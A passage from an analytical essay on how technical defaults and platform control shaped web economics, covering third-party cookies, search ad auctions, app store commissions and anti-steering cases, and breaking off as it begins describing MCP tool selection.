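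Google had planned to let users choose instead, but in April 2025 it decided against a separate prompt for that too. According to the law firm Hunton, Google cited "divergent perspectives" among publishers, developers, regulators and the advertising industry. The CMA's page on the *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes* records that, two months later, the CMA proposed to release Google from its commitments because the change they covered was no longer going to happen.

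The replacement did not last much longer. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) announced that Google would retire Topics and most of the other functions, citing low adoption. Google kept a few that other browsers had also adopted, including one that gives a third party a separate cookie on each site. According to Windows Report's *Google Is Scrapping Privacy Sandbox APIs as Chrome Keeps Third-Party Cookies*, Google would remove the retired functions in Chrome 150. The low adoption is hardly surprising, since advertising companies had little reason to rebuild their systems around the Sandbox while the old cookies still worked and Google kept delaying their removal.

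It is unclear whether Google kept the cookies to protect its advertising income. Removing them might well have hurt Google's competitors more than Google, which is why the CMA intervened. Apple could make the same change without asking anybody because it did not run an advertising system that publishers depended on. In Chrome, the change would have protected users from other companies, but it would also have strengthened Google.

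### Signals with a law behind them

Global Privacy Control, which a group of publishers, browser makers and researchers launched in 2020, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. The browser adds `Sec-GPC: 1` to its requests to tell sites that the user doesn't want their data sold or shared. The difference is that California's privacy rules require the businesses they cover to treat the signal as a valid legal request. In 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Colorado and several other states have similar requirements.

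Some browsers, such as Brave, send the signal by default, and Firefox has a setting for it. Chrome and Safari users have needed an add-on. From 1 January 2027, a California law signed in October 2025 will require browsers to include an easily found setting for such a signal. The law doesn't require them to switch it on, so Merriman's point about the 99% still applies. The signal also leaves the cookie in place and restricts only what a business may do with the data, so its effect depends on regulators finding violations.

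Under European law, by contrast, websites need consent before they set tracking cookies. This led to consent banners, which many people click away. A 2017 proposal would have moved the choice into browser settings, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 after years of deadlock. In November 2025 the Commission revived the idea in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Users would set their choice once, browsers would send it in machine-readable form, and websites would have to respect it. Media companies would be exempt because the Commission accepted that they depend on advertising. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, after which browser makers would have four years to comply. Figueiredo and Newman (2025), in *As Meta, Google find cookies hard to give up*, reported that at the end of the year British and EU regulators said privacy-protecting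 alternatives still needed more work.

### What publishers would lose

The exemption for media companies is based on the claim, which Goland was already making in 1997, that websites cannot manage without tracking. Estimates of how much advertising revenue they would lose without it range from 4% to more than half.

The highest estimate of how much cookies add to publishers' revenue comes from Google. Ravichandran and Korula (2019), in *Effect of Disabling Third-Party Cookies on Publisher Revenue*, disabled cookies for a random share of visitors to 500 large publishers that used Google's ad system. The average publisher earned 52% less from these visitors than from the others. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, examined millions of ad sales at one large US media company. After adjusting for other differences between visitors, they found that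 a cookie raised revenue by only about 4%, or $0.00008 per advertisement.

Random assignment makes Google's comparison more reliable, since people who delete cookies may differ from those who don't in ways that no adjustment captures. In *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, Laub, Miller and Skiera (2022) found that prices across 42 million ads from 111 publishers were about 60% lower without tracking, but only 18% lower after adjusting for differences among users, advertisers and publishers.

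In Google's experiment, however, only some visitors lost their cookies, so advertisers could spend the same money on the others. If nobody had cookies, they could not do this, and some of the money would probably go to ads chosen by the subject of the page. The loss for publishers as a whole could then be well below 52%, though there is little reason to expect it to be as low as 4%. No study can measure what publishers would earn today if browsers had refused third-party cookies since 1997 and the industry had developed without them.

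### How much the standard explains

The three questions for separating a standard from market power have fairly clear answers here. Another design was available, since the stricter rule had been published in 1997 and Safari soon showed that a browser could work with something close to it. Two companies controlled the choice, and they competed for users but earned their money from businesses. When companies tried to change the default, the result depended on the company. Apple succeeded, Mozilla followed after some hesitation, and Google gave up.

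Apple had some stake in advertising, because Google paid it to be Safari's default search engine. But that income came from searches, so blocking third-party cookies did little to threaten it.

The written standard had almost no effect on tracking, because the IETF could not make anyone follow it. Netscape's design mattered more. It made tracking easy by handling cookies for third-party images in the same way as cookies for the page the user had requested, and because this was the default, it applied to nearly everyone. Advertisers would have wanted to track people under any design, and some would have found other means, but these would have been harder to use and reached fewer users. The default mattered less to companies with large websites of their own because, as Kristol pointed out in 2001, a site that serves its own ads can profile its visitors without third-party cookies.

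## Web search: how advertising became the source of payment

Websites came to depend on advertising partly because it was hard to charge readers, although the web's designers had expected some pages to cost money. Web servers answer requests with three-digit HTTP status codes, such as 404 for a missing page, and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, reserved 402 for "Payment Required". According to Carvalho (2015), a developer who asked him about the code, Berners-Lee had "scribbled down" 402 so that the web could carry both paid and unpaid content, and had expected it to be quite important.

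Raggett (1994), in *Re: http hooks for payment for services?*, explained to other web developers how HTTP could support payment. A server would answer a request with status code 402 and list the charging schemes it accepted. The browser would then repeat the request with a `ChargeTo` line specifying how the user would pay. Raggett added that this still needed some way to authorise the payment, and no common method followed. MDN's reference page *402 Payment Required* still describes the code as reserved for future use. The payment protocol x402 now revives it, and the IETF draft *Payment Auth Scheme* (September 2026) would give it a defined use.

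### Why small payments failed

Companies tried to fill the gap with systems for small payments. Herzberg and Yochai built MiniPay at IBM because credit card fees and delays made cards unsuitable for small amounts. In *Micropayments History*, Kardell (2024) lists many rival schemes from the 1990s and recalls web usability expert Jakob Nielsen's 1998 prediction that most sites without products to sell would switch to micropayments within two years.

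The W3C tried to make these schemes work together. Under the plan described in W3C's *Electronic Commerce*, a web page would carry the price of each paid link in a standard format, so the browser could show it before the user clicked. After the click, the browser would request payment from a "wallet", a program that held the user's money, and the server would release the page once the wallet paid. Users could have had wallets from several companies. The W3C published a draft of the price format in August 1999 but held it back until companies had more experience with it. According to W3C's *Micropayment API Working Group*, the group that was to connect browsers to wallets closed in June 2001.

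One explanation for the failure of micropayments is missing infrastructure. Marginal Revolution's *Arguments against micropayments* (2003) relays the argument that even tiny payments must eventually clear through financial institutions. Nobody could do this more cheaply than the card companies, and they did not find very small payments worth handling.

In *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs*, Szabo expected micropayments to fail even if making them cost nothing. A reader has to decide whether a page is worth two cents before reading it, and that decision may take more effort than two cents is worth. Checking the bill is also hard because a summary can hide small overcharges and few people would read a full list. Szabo considered letting software agents decide but objected that somebody other than the customer programs them. Finding out whether an agent served the customer or the seller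 might be at least as hard as reading the full bill.

Odlyzko (2003) agreed in *The case against micropayments* that the technology was good enough. People often prefer a flat rate even when it costs them more. One AOL customer complained of being cheated by hourly charges, learned that the flat rate of $19.95 a month would cost more, and still wanted it. After AOL switched to flat rates in 1996, the average subscriber's time online tripled within a year. Sellers also had reasons to avoid small charges, because bundles usually earn more and metering discourages use. Levine (2026) wrote that "people hate them" in *History of the Economics of the Internet?*, replying in July 2026 to somebody on an internet history mailing list who had asked what happened to micropayments.

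Odlyzko's evidence that people prefer subscriptions to metering is better, but it doesn't show that they prefer advertising to subscriptions. A search company could have charged a monthly fee by credit card without code 402 or any wallet. The missing payment standard is therefore a weak explanation for free search, though it may explain why nobody sold single pages for two cents.

### Brin and Page's warning

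Google's founders were among the early critics of advertising in search. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described Google when it was still a Stanford research project. In an appendix, Brin and Page wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". When they searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They doubted that a search engine could justify that result to companies paying it to advertise phones.

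The appendix describes two kinds of bias. In the first, a search engine deliberately favours some companies. It can sell places in its results, as OpenText reportedly did until a public outcry, or more discreetly add a little to the scores of friendly companies and subtract a little from their competitors'. The second kind can arise without any deliberate favour, because a company that earns money from ads has less reason to fix a fault that sells them. Brin and Page had noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when they searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to that search, which it would not have needed if the search engine had worked better. Brin and Page could not show that the omission was deliberate, and one example is weak evidence about the whole industry.

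Brin and Page concluded that there should be a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm". Google became a company that same year.

### From GoTo to AdWords

Early web advertising did not suit small businesses. From 1994, websites sold ads by the thousand showings, in individually negotiated contracts that usually cost at least a few thousand dollars a month (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006, *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*). In 1997, GoTo.com began letting advertisers bid on search words instead. An advertiser paid only when a user clicked, and the highest bidder's link came first. GoTo, later renamed Overture, soon supplied paid links to Yahoo and MSN as well.

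Advertisers paid what they had bid, which made the bidding unstable. Edelman and colleagues imagine two ad positions, one with 200 clicks an hour and the other with 100, and three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The second advertiser bids $2.01 to beat the third. The first bids $2.02 to get the top position, the second answers with $2.03, and so on. When the bids reach just over $3, the second advertiser would earn more from the lower position at $2.01, so it lowers its bid to that amount. The first then drops to $2.02, and the cycle repeats. Advertisers bought software to change their bids automatically, and the constant changes strained GoTo's servers.

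Google's AdWords Select, introduced in February 2002, changed two rules of search ad auctions. It charged each advertiser only as much as it needed to stay ahead of the next one, so advertisers had little to gain from constantly adjusting their bids. It also took into account how likely users were to click on each ad. In 2005, these auctions brought in over 98% of Google's $6.14 billion in revenue.

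### How the auction works

Varian (2009), in *Online Ad Auctions*, gives the rules, which come down to two formulas:

rank score = bid × quality

price per click = (next bid × next quality) ÷ own quality

"Next" refers to the advertiser one place below. In the simplest version, quality is the predicted share of users who will click on the ad. Suppose three shops bid on "running shoes" and the page has room for two ads:

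| Shop | Bid per click | Quality | Rank score | Position | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $2.50 | 4% | 0.10 | First | $4.00 × 2% ÷ 4% = $2.00 |
| A | $4.00 | 2% | 0.08 | Second | $3.00 × 1% ÷ 2% = $1.50 |
| C | $3.00 | 1% | 0.03 | Not shown | – |

Shop B bid the least but gets the best position. If both positions are equally visible, 1,000 searches bring B 40 clicks and A 20, and the search engine earns $80 + $30 = $110. If it ranked the same bids by price alone and charged each shop the next bid, it would show A and C and earn $60 + $25 = $85 from half as many clicks. Relevant ads therefore earn the search engine more, which is the best answer to Brin and Page's warning. Google (2008) told advertisers that an ad with twice the quality of another would get about twice as many clicks and cost half as much per click.

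However, an ad can attract many clicks without being a good offer. Suppose the two shops that sell the same shoes for $124 and $139 each pay their supplier $100 a pair. If one click in 20 leads to a sale, a click is worth up to $1.20 to the cheaper shop and $1.95 to the more expensive one. With equal quality scores, the more expensive shop can outbid the cheaper one for the top position. To match it, the cheaper shop would need a sale from about one click in 12, which may well happen if users compare prices but is less likely if they buy from the first link.

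The quality figure also gives the search engine some control over prices. If Google raised shop A's quality from 2% to 2.4%, the order would stay the same, but B would pay $2.40 instead of $2.00. In *United States v. Google*, the US government's case over Google's search monopoly, the court described a practice with this effect, which Google called "squashing". At first, quality was only the estimated click rate. Google later added other factors, which made its prices harder for advertisers to check, as Edelman and colleagues noted.

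According to Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz (2024), in *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction*, this format became the de facto industry standard. Amazon uses it for sponsored products, Apple for ads in its App Store, and travel sites such as Booking and Expedia for hotels. Other companies copied a method that made money, with no standards body involved.

### Labels that made paid ranking acceptable

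In July 2001, the consumer group Commercial Alert complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that seven search companies were passing off advertisements as results. The FTC (2002) took no formal action but asked search engines to label paid rankings clearly. Eleven of the companies' twelve sites already separated paid links from the others, though some used vague labels such as "Resources" or "Partner Search Results". FTC staff were more critical of paid inclusion, where a site pays to be in the index at all. None of the companies that used it disclosed it adequately.

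The FTC cited a US survey in which 60% of internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees for prominent positions. If a search engine clearly disclosed this, 30% said they would be less likely to use it and 10% more likely, while 56% said it would make no difference. A search company could therefore expect to keep most of its users if it labelled its ads, and it could avoid trouble with the regulator by following the FTC's letter.

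Ad labels later became less clear. In 2013, the FTC wrote to seven general search engines, including Google and Bing, and 17 specialised ones. Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After "Decline In Compliance"* quotes the letter as saying that companies followed the 2002 guidance at first but had since become less careful. The background shading that set ads apart had grown fainter. Truth in Advertising cites a 2012 survey in which nearly half of searchers did not recognise the ads at the top of the page. The FTC again asked for clear labels and visual cues, and extended its advice to voice assistants and future forms of search.

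Even perfect ad labels address only part of the 1998 warning. They would have shown users which OpenText results were paid, but users would still not have known why the airline's homepage was missing, however large the label on its ad.

### Paying to be the default

For years, Google has shared its advertising revenue with Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and mobile networks in return for being the default search engine on browsers and phones. The US Justice Department sued over these contracts in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used them to illegally maintain monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results.

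The opinion put Google's share of US searches at nearly 90%, and nearly 95% on mobile devices. About half of all US searches came through browsers and devices covered by the contracts. Google paid $26.3 billion under these contracts in 2021, and it paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022. According to Mehta, the payments sustained themselves. More searches gave Google more data on what users clicked, which improved its results and ads, and the extra income helped it outbid competitors for the next contract.

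Defaults clearly affect what people use. Bing had about 80% of searches on Microsoft's browser, Edge, where it is the default, but only a few per cent of the market elsewhere. Part of that difference may be that some Edge users like Bing. Quality also matters. After Mozilla made Yahoo the default in Firefox for US users in 2014, many of them switched back to Google, and Mozilla did the same in 2017. Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine, and Vaheesan (2026), a critic of Google, writes in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google originally won its users with a clean page and excellent results.

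In September 2025, Mehta declined to make Google sell Chrome. He also let it keep paying for default placement, partly because browser and phone makers depended on the money. He instead banned exclusive contracts, including for Google's AI app Gemini, and required Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. His final judgment also limited default contracts to one year. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, considers these remedies far too mild.

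Both sides appealed. In July, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported that the government wanted the court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision that let Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others. The states that joined the case warn that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the gains from its illegal conduct, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. In October, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported Google's argument that it competed on the merits and that doing so is never illegal. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the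 existing remedies, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes.

### What pushed search towards advertising

No standard required search engines to rely on advertising, so the case for blaming a protocol is much weaker here than with cookies. The W3C had worked out a way for users to pay for pages through their browsers, and companies could sell subscriptions without using that method. Search companies chose advertising separately, and many then followed Google. When regulators demanded clearer labels, the companies changed how their ads looked but continued to make their money from advertising.

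The lack of a payment layer probably mattered more to publishers than to the search engines that sent them visitors. Publishers had no easy way to charge for a single visit, so they had good reason to show ads and welcome free traffic from search.

Open crawling, the automatic copying of web pages, made it easy to start a search engine. Brin and Page downloaded 26 million pages in roughly nine days without negotiating with each site. A convention called robots.txt let websites ask crawlers to stay away, but it had no field for a price or for conditions on how a search engine ranked pages or earned money. Open crawling helped Google replace older search engines, and it would have helped a subscription service just as much. It left search engine operators free to choose how to earn money.

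Default placement did more to preserve the advertising model than to create it. Google was already popular and profitable before its payments for default placement reached billions of dollars a year. But a competitor without advertising income can offer Apple little for the same placement, so the contracts favour companies that earn a lot from each search. This advantage comes mainly from market power, although it works through a technical default.

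Paid search engines have a short record. Neeva, co-founded by a former head of Google's advertising business, offered ad-free search by subscription and closed its consumer service in 2023. Its founders said it had been easier to persuade people to pay than to get them to try a new search engine. They had a reason to blame distribution rather than their product, but their account fits the evidence from Edge. Kagi, which has charged for search since 2022, had tens of thousands of paying members in 2025. Some people will evidently pay for ad-free search, but two small companies are too little evidence to estimate how many would have paid if Google had not been free and already on their phones.

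## App stores: how store rules set fees and limited what apps could tell users

Apple decides which apps iPhone owners can install. To offer an iPhone app, a company normally has to accept Apple's contract, which sets a commission on digital sales and for years restricted what the app could tell users about buying elsewhere. Google had similar rules for its Android store, although Android phones could always install apps from other sources.

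### How a security check enforces a contract

An app normally reaches an iPhone in four steps:

1. The developer joins Apple's programme for $99 a year and agrees to its terms.
2. The developer submits the app, and Apple's reviewers check it against guidelines that cover payments as well as safety.
3. If they approve it, Apple adds a digital signature, which proves that nobody has altered the app since.
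4. The iPhone checks the signature and refuses to run an app without a valid one.

This check, called code signing, protects users from malicious programs and has nothing to do with money. But only Apple could provide the signature, so it could refuse to sign a safe app that sold e-books through the app's own checkout. The IETF had no such way to enforce its cookie rule, and browser makers ignored the rule.

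### The commission and the anti-steering rule

The App Store opened in July 2008 with about 500 apps. Developers set their own prices and Apple kept 30% of each sale. At first the commission applied only to the price of the app, but in 2009 Apple added a system for purchases inside apps.

In February 2011, Apple announced that apps selling digital subscriptions also had to offer them through its in-app purchase system, at a price no higher than the publisher charged elsewhere. It also banned links to outside stores. Steve Jobs argued that Apple should earn a share only when Apple, rather than the publisher, brought in the subscriber. Apple dropped the price condition that June but kept the ban on links, and Amazon removed the store button from its Kindle app a month later. Kindle users could still buy books in a browser, but they had to think of doing so without a link in the app.

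Lawyers call such a ban an anti-steering rule. "Steering" here means telling customers where else they can buy, which usually helps them. This meaning is older than the one used for agents. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Apple's original terms in Europe set a commission of 30%, or 15% for certain developers, required apps to use Apple's payment system, and banned them from directing users to other offers.

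Suppose a music app costs $10 a month and its developer pays the app store's standard commission. If the developer sells the subscription on its own website instead, it pays roughly 3% plus 30 cents per card payment.

| How the user pays | Apple's share of $10 | Card costs | Developer keeps | Price at which the developer would keep $7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the app, 30% commission | $3.00 | – | $7.00 | $10.00 |
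| On the website, no commission | – | $0.60 | $9.40 | $7.53 |
| Through a link, 27% commission | $2.70 | $0.60 | $6.70 | $10.43 |

On its website, the developer could cut the price by almost a quarter and earn as much as it did through the app store. The anti-steering rule kept it from mentioning this in the app, where most users would see it. It is less certain that users would get the lower price. A 2025 study that Apple commissioned from the consultancy Analysis Group found that developers who paid lower commissions in Europe had kept or raised their prices on about nine in ten products. Apple had an interest in that result, but no rule requires developers to pass on their savings. The ban on links also made price cuts less worthwhile, since a developer gains few customers from an offer it cannot advertise in the app.

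### The case for the store rules

Apple defends its rules mainly as security measures. When it announced new European terms, Apple (2026) argued that a criminal who distributes apps through a website could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. It also cited risks to children, and its European terms don't let App Store apps link users under 13 to websites for purchases. Apple reported in 2025 that it had blocked more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions over five years.

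That figure is Apple's own. *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary, reports that some Apple engineers compared the store's defences to a butter knife in a gunfight. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Epic's case against Apple, still accepted in 2021 that unrestricted distribution would probably reduce security. But she also found that Apple could review an app and then let the developer distribute it elsewhere. Apple now does this in Europe, where apps from outside its store must pass a basic check called Notarization.

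The security argument is weaker for requiring payment through Apple. Someone who buys $139 running shoes in a shop's iPhone app can pay by card, and Apple takes no commission, because the rule covers only digital goods. If card payments are safe enough for shoes, they should be safe enough for a $10 subscription. Apple's system does make it easier for users to cancel subscriptions and request refunds, but Apple could compete for customers on that basis.

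Both companies also argue that the commission pays for the platform. Google says its service fee reflects the value of Android and the Play store, and charges it even when the developer handles payment. Apps without digital sales, such as those of banks and shoe shops, use the same tools for little or nothing, so developers who sell games and subscriptions cover most of the cost. The need to cover these costs doesn't explain why the commission should be 30%. Gonzalez Rogers accepted an estimate by Epic's expert that the App Store's operating margin exceeded 75%. Apple disputed the estimate, saying it did not calculate the store's profits separately.

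### Epic v. Apple

Epic Games makes Fortnite, a free game that sells virtual currency. In August 2020, Epic added its own payment option to the iPhone and Android versions and charged $7.99 for a bundle that cost $9.99 through the stores. Apple and Google removed the game the same day, and Epic sued both.

Epic lost most of its case against Apple, including the claim that Apple was an illegal monopolist. But Gonzalez Rogers found that the anti-steering rule violated California's unfair competition law and ordered Apple to let developers include buttons and links to other ways of paying. The order took effect in January 2024, after the appeals. Apple then allowed the links but charged 27% on purchases within seven days of a tap on the link, or 12% for small developers and subscriptions in their second year, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your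 numbers* (2026). As the table shows, the music app's developer would keep 30 cents less if the user paid through the link than if the user paid in the app.

*Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal in Epic App Store Case* (Park, 2026) reports that Apple also added warning screens and extra clicks. The later ruling quotes internal messages in which employees favoured wording for the warning because it sounded scary. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links.

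On 30 April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in wilful contempt of court and barred it from charging any commission on linked purchases. That December, the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a permanent ban on fees went too far. It allowed Apple to charge for costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to support links, once the lower court had approved a rate. In August 2026, Apple asked to charge 15% for standard apps, 10% for subscription renewals and partner programmes, and 5% for small developers. According to a report quoted in *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee* (Tsai, 2026), a fee based only on the direct cost of links would be zero. Apple objects that this would ignore the value it provides to developers.

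The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a judge can punish a company for conduct that defeats the purpose of an order but isn't mentioned in its text. The 2021 order did not mention commissions. The court will hear arguments on 11 January 2027, and 32 states, Washington, D.C., Spotify and Microsoft have backed Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). If Apple wins, it would still have to allow links, but Indie Tooling thinks the 27% fee could return.

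### Epic v. Google

Android's technical rules were looser than Apple's from the start, but Google fared worse in court. In December 2023, a jury unanimously found that Google had an illegal monopoly over Android apps. Google had discouraged phone makers from installing or promoting other stores, so few users came across one. In October 2024, Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores inside the Play store and give them access to Play's full catalogue of apps.

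Google and Epic then proposed a settlement in November 2025 that would have spared Google from carrying rival stores, alongside a business partnership worth $800 million. The economist Nancy Rose told the court that the settlement was unlikely to help competitors overcome their "long-standing network-effect disadvantage" in time (Tsai, 2026, *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*). Competitors have this disadvantage because users go to the store with the most apps, and developers go to the store with the most users. The companies withdrew the proposal in July 2026, and Donato's original order applied again.

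Google began to carry rival stores in the United States on 22 July. Siddiqui (2026), in *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*, reported that each store would pay $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews, and that developers could withhold their apps. Three weeks later, Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" in front of Judge Donato and got physical shops such as Walmart. Users who did find a rival store had to press "View" before they saw an "Install" button, a step not required for ordinary apps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*, reports that Donato gave Google a week to fix such problems and called one extra banner friction with "no purpose whatsoever". The order runs for three years, and Donato wants monthly reports, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports,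 Judge Says*.

### The European decisions

The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further than the American court orders against Apple by requiring the company to allow other app stores as well as links to outside offers. In January 2024, Apple announced that it would permit both, with new charges. Developers who accepted the new terms owed €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026). An app with two million such installations would have owed €500,000 a year, regardless of its revenue. Apple also charged a commission on purchases made within seven days of a user following a link.

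After the European Commission objected, Apple revised its rules in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell users. It found that Apple had not shown its restrictions to be necessary and proportionate, and banned conduct with "an equivalent object or effect", according to SCL's *European Commission issues Apple with fine under Digital Markets Act*. The Commission meant that wording to cover responses like the one Apple had made in the United States.

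Apple responded with another set of charges, including 2% for bringing in the customer and 5–13% for store services. In August 2026, it announced that a single commission would replace these charges and the fee per installation on 1 October. The standard rate for linked purchases is now 15%, equal to the maximum of the two old fees combined. Wolters Kluwer argues that Apple has mostly rearranged and renamed fees that broke the law.

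The head of Aptoide, a rival app store, was more positive, telling Xinhua that dropping the fee per installation could make competition fairer. The Commission welcomed the new terms but has not closed its case, and Apple is still contesting the fine in court, according to iGeeksBlog's *EU welcomes Apple's new App Store terms, Epic calls them junk fees*.

### What developers pay in late 2026

The table gives the standard commission on digital goods, with the reduced rate in brackets. Apple's reduced rates apply to, among others, small developers and subscriptions after their first year. Google's apply to all subscriptions and a developer's first $1 million in annual earnings.

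| Payment route | Apple, US | Apple, EU | Google Play, US, UK and European Economic Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| The store's own system | 30% (15%) | 26% (15%) | 25% (15%) |
| Another system inside the app | Not permitted | 20% (10%) | 20% (10%) |
| A link to the developer's website | 0% for now | 15% (10%) | 20% (10%) |

Google's figures apply to users who first installed or updated the app after the new fees began on 30 June. Google now charges separately for the service and for billing (Feng, 2026, *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play*). For existing users, the standard service fee on purchases inside the app is 25%, plus 5% if Google handles the payment. In the EU, Apple charges 5% for apps from outside its store, although iGeeksBlog reports that operators of small app stores can get this waived.

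Most of these rates are lower than the 30% of 2008, which Apple still charges in the United States for standard purchases through its own system. But the lower rates often give developers little reason to send users elsewhere. If the music app's subscription costs $10 on Android, the developer keeps $8.50 after paying Google 15%. Through a link, it pays Google $1.00 and card costs of $0.60, including a fixed 30 cents, and keeps $8.40. On a $100 annual subscription, the developer would keep more through the link, because the fixed 30 cents is a smaller share of the price. PPC Land reports that under Google's earlier terms, developers who used another payment system got a discount of only 4%, or 40 cents on a $10 purchase, which would not have covered the card costs.

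A court or regulator can strike down a rule while leaving much of its effect in place. Developers gained the right to link, but Apple's fee removed the financial benefit and its warnings discouraged users from following the links. Donato ordered access to rival stores, but Google's search results made them hard to find. Some of these obstacles may have been honest mistakes or had security reasons, but the store owner had little incentive to remove them. Banning equivalent conduct, as the Commission did, is better in theory, but someone still has to decide which fees and screens are equivalent, and so far that has taken years each time.

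### When store owners used their control for users

The same control has also protected users from app developers. Early iPhone and Android software left personal data largely open to apps. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that Apple and Google limited what apps could collect only after several years, a series of privacy scandals and action by the US Federal Trade Commission. In February 2012, for example, a programmer found that the social network Path was uploading users' entire address books. Later that year, Apple began requiring apps to ask before reading contacts. In 2015, Android began letting users refuse an app access to contacts or location individually. Before then, they had to accept every permission the app listed or not install it.

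These permissions worked because the operating system controlled the data. An app could not read the address book unless the operating system allowed it, so permissions, unlike Do Not Track, did not depend on the goodwill of the company that wanted the data. But permissions control only whether an app gets the data. A user who shares their location with a weather app cannot tell whether its developer sells it, and Genasci Smith and colleagues note that data brokers built a business on information from smartphone apps.

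Apple went further in April 2021 with App Tracking Transparency. Until then, each iPhone had given apps an advertising identifier, which worked much like a third-party cookie and let companies match a person's activity across apps. Apps now have to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the phone returns a row of zeros instead of the identifier. This reversed the default that Netscape and Microsoft had chosen for cookies. Analytics companies later estimated that about a quarter to a third of users agreed to tracking. Meta estimated that the change would cost it around $10 billion in revenue in 2022.

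*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple began requiring user consent for access to the phone's advertising identifier. The apps contained about as much tracking software as before, and nine of them worked out a shared identifier from other details of the phone. Apple's rules forbid this, but its reviewers cannot easily see what happens on a developer's servers. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian et al., 2023) linked the change to less financial fraud. After it took effect, a 10% larger share of iPhone users in a US zip code was associated with about 3% fewer fraud complaints.

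Apple also stood to gain from the prompts. It sells advertisements in the App Store, and its own use of customer data did not trigger the same prompt, because Apple defined tracking as combining data from different companies. Apps that earned less from advertising also had more reason to charge users, and Apple takes a commission on those payments. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it introduced the prompts, though the authority did not object to their purpose. Apple has since revised its tracking rules in Europe, according to 150sec, and iClarified's *Apple Revises EU App Store Terms* (2026) reported that it had agreed to rework the prompts in Germany. The prompts protected users where their interests coincided with Apple's, but the anti-steering rule kept useful information from them because sharing it would have cost Apple money.

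### Technical control and market power

Apple could have run its App Store differently at any point. Its Mac computers ran programs from any source, and Android allowed other stores. Apple could also have reviewed iPhone apps for safety without regulating how they charged. It chose its terms alone, without a standards body or a contest between rival systems. Developers accepted its 30% commission in 2008, when Apple was still a small phone maker without a dominant position. Apple later had far more customers, whom developers could not easily give up even if they disliked the terms.

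Code signing does not explain the size of the commission, since a popular store can evidently charge as much without controlling the device. Steam, the largest store for computer games, has also charged 30% as its standard rate, although anyone can install a game on a PC without it. Android users, too, could install other stores, but Google kept its position through agreements with phone makers and the network effects that Rose described.

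Apple's technical control over apps, through code signing, made more difference to the anti-steering rule than to the fees. Without it, a developer could have put a forbidden link in its app and left Apple to sue. Code signing let Apple reject the app instead, and let it add new fees and warnings whenever a court removed an old restriction. Market power was the main cause of the fees, while code signing made the accompanying rules easy to enforce. A directory of agent tools could give its owner similar power over services if agents used only the tools listed there. A proposed US right for people to bring their own agents to online services would do little for them if the services could charge whatever they liked for each visit.

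## Tool protocols: what decides which services an agent can use

Anyone can publish a tool server without asking permission, because MCP has no equivalent of the signature an iPhone checks before running an app. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) draws on 367,174 tool records, some of them duplicates, from five public registries. An agent can use only a small share of these tools. Its operator decides which servers it connects to, and the model then picks among their tools by reading text that the tools' providers wrote.

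### One search for shoes, step by step

In MCP's terms, the operator's application is the "host". For each tool server it runs a separate "client", a small component that passes messages back and forth. Under the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, a search for running shoes goes as follows:

1. The host opens a connection to a shop's server. The July version removed the opening handshake, so every message now states the protocol version and the features that the agent's software supports. It should also name the software, which lets the shop see whose agent is asking.
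2. The client sends a request called `tools/list`. The server returns its tools, each with a name, usually a description, and an input schema, which specifies the information that the tool accepts.
3. The host gives the model the user's request and the tools from all connected servers. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends these to the shop in a `tools/call` message.
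5. The server runs the search and returns the result. The model reads it and then shows the user some shoes, calls another tool or stops.

A shop following the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) could describe its search like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_shoes",
  "description": "Search running shoes by size and price. Returns pairs in stock.",
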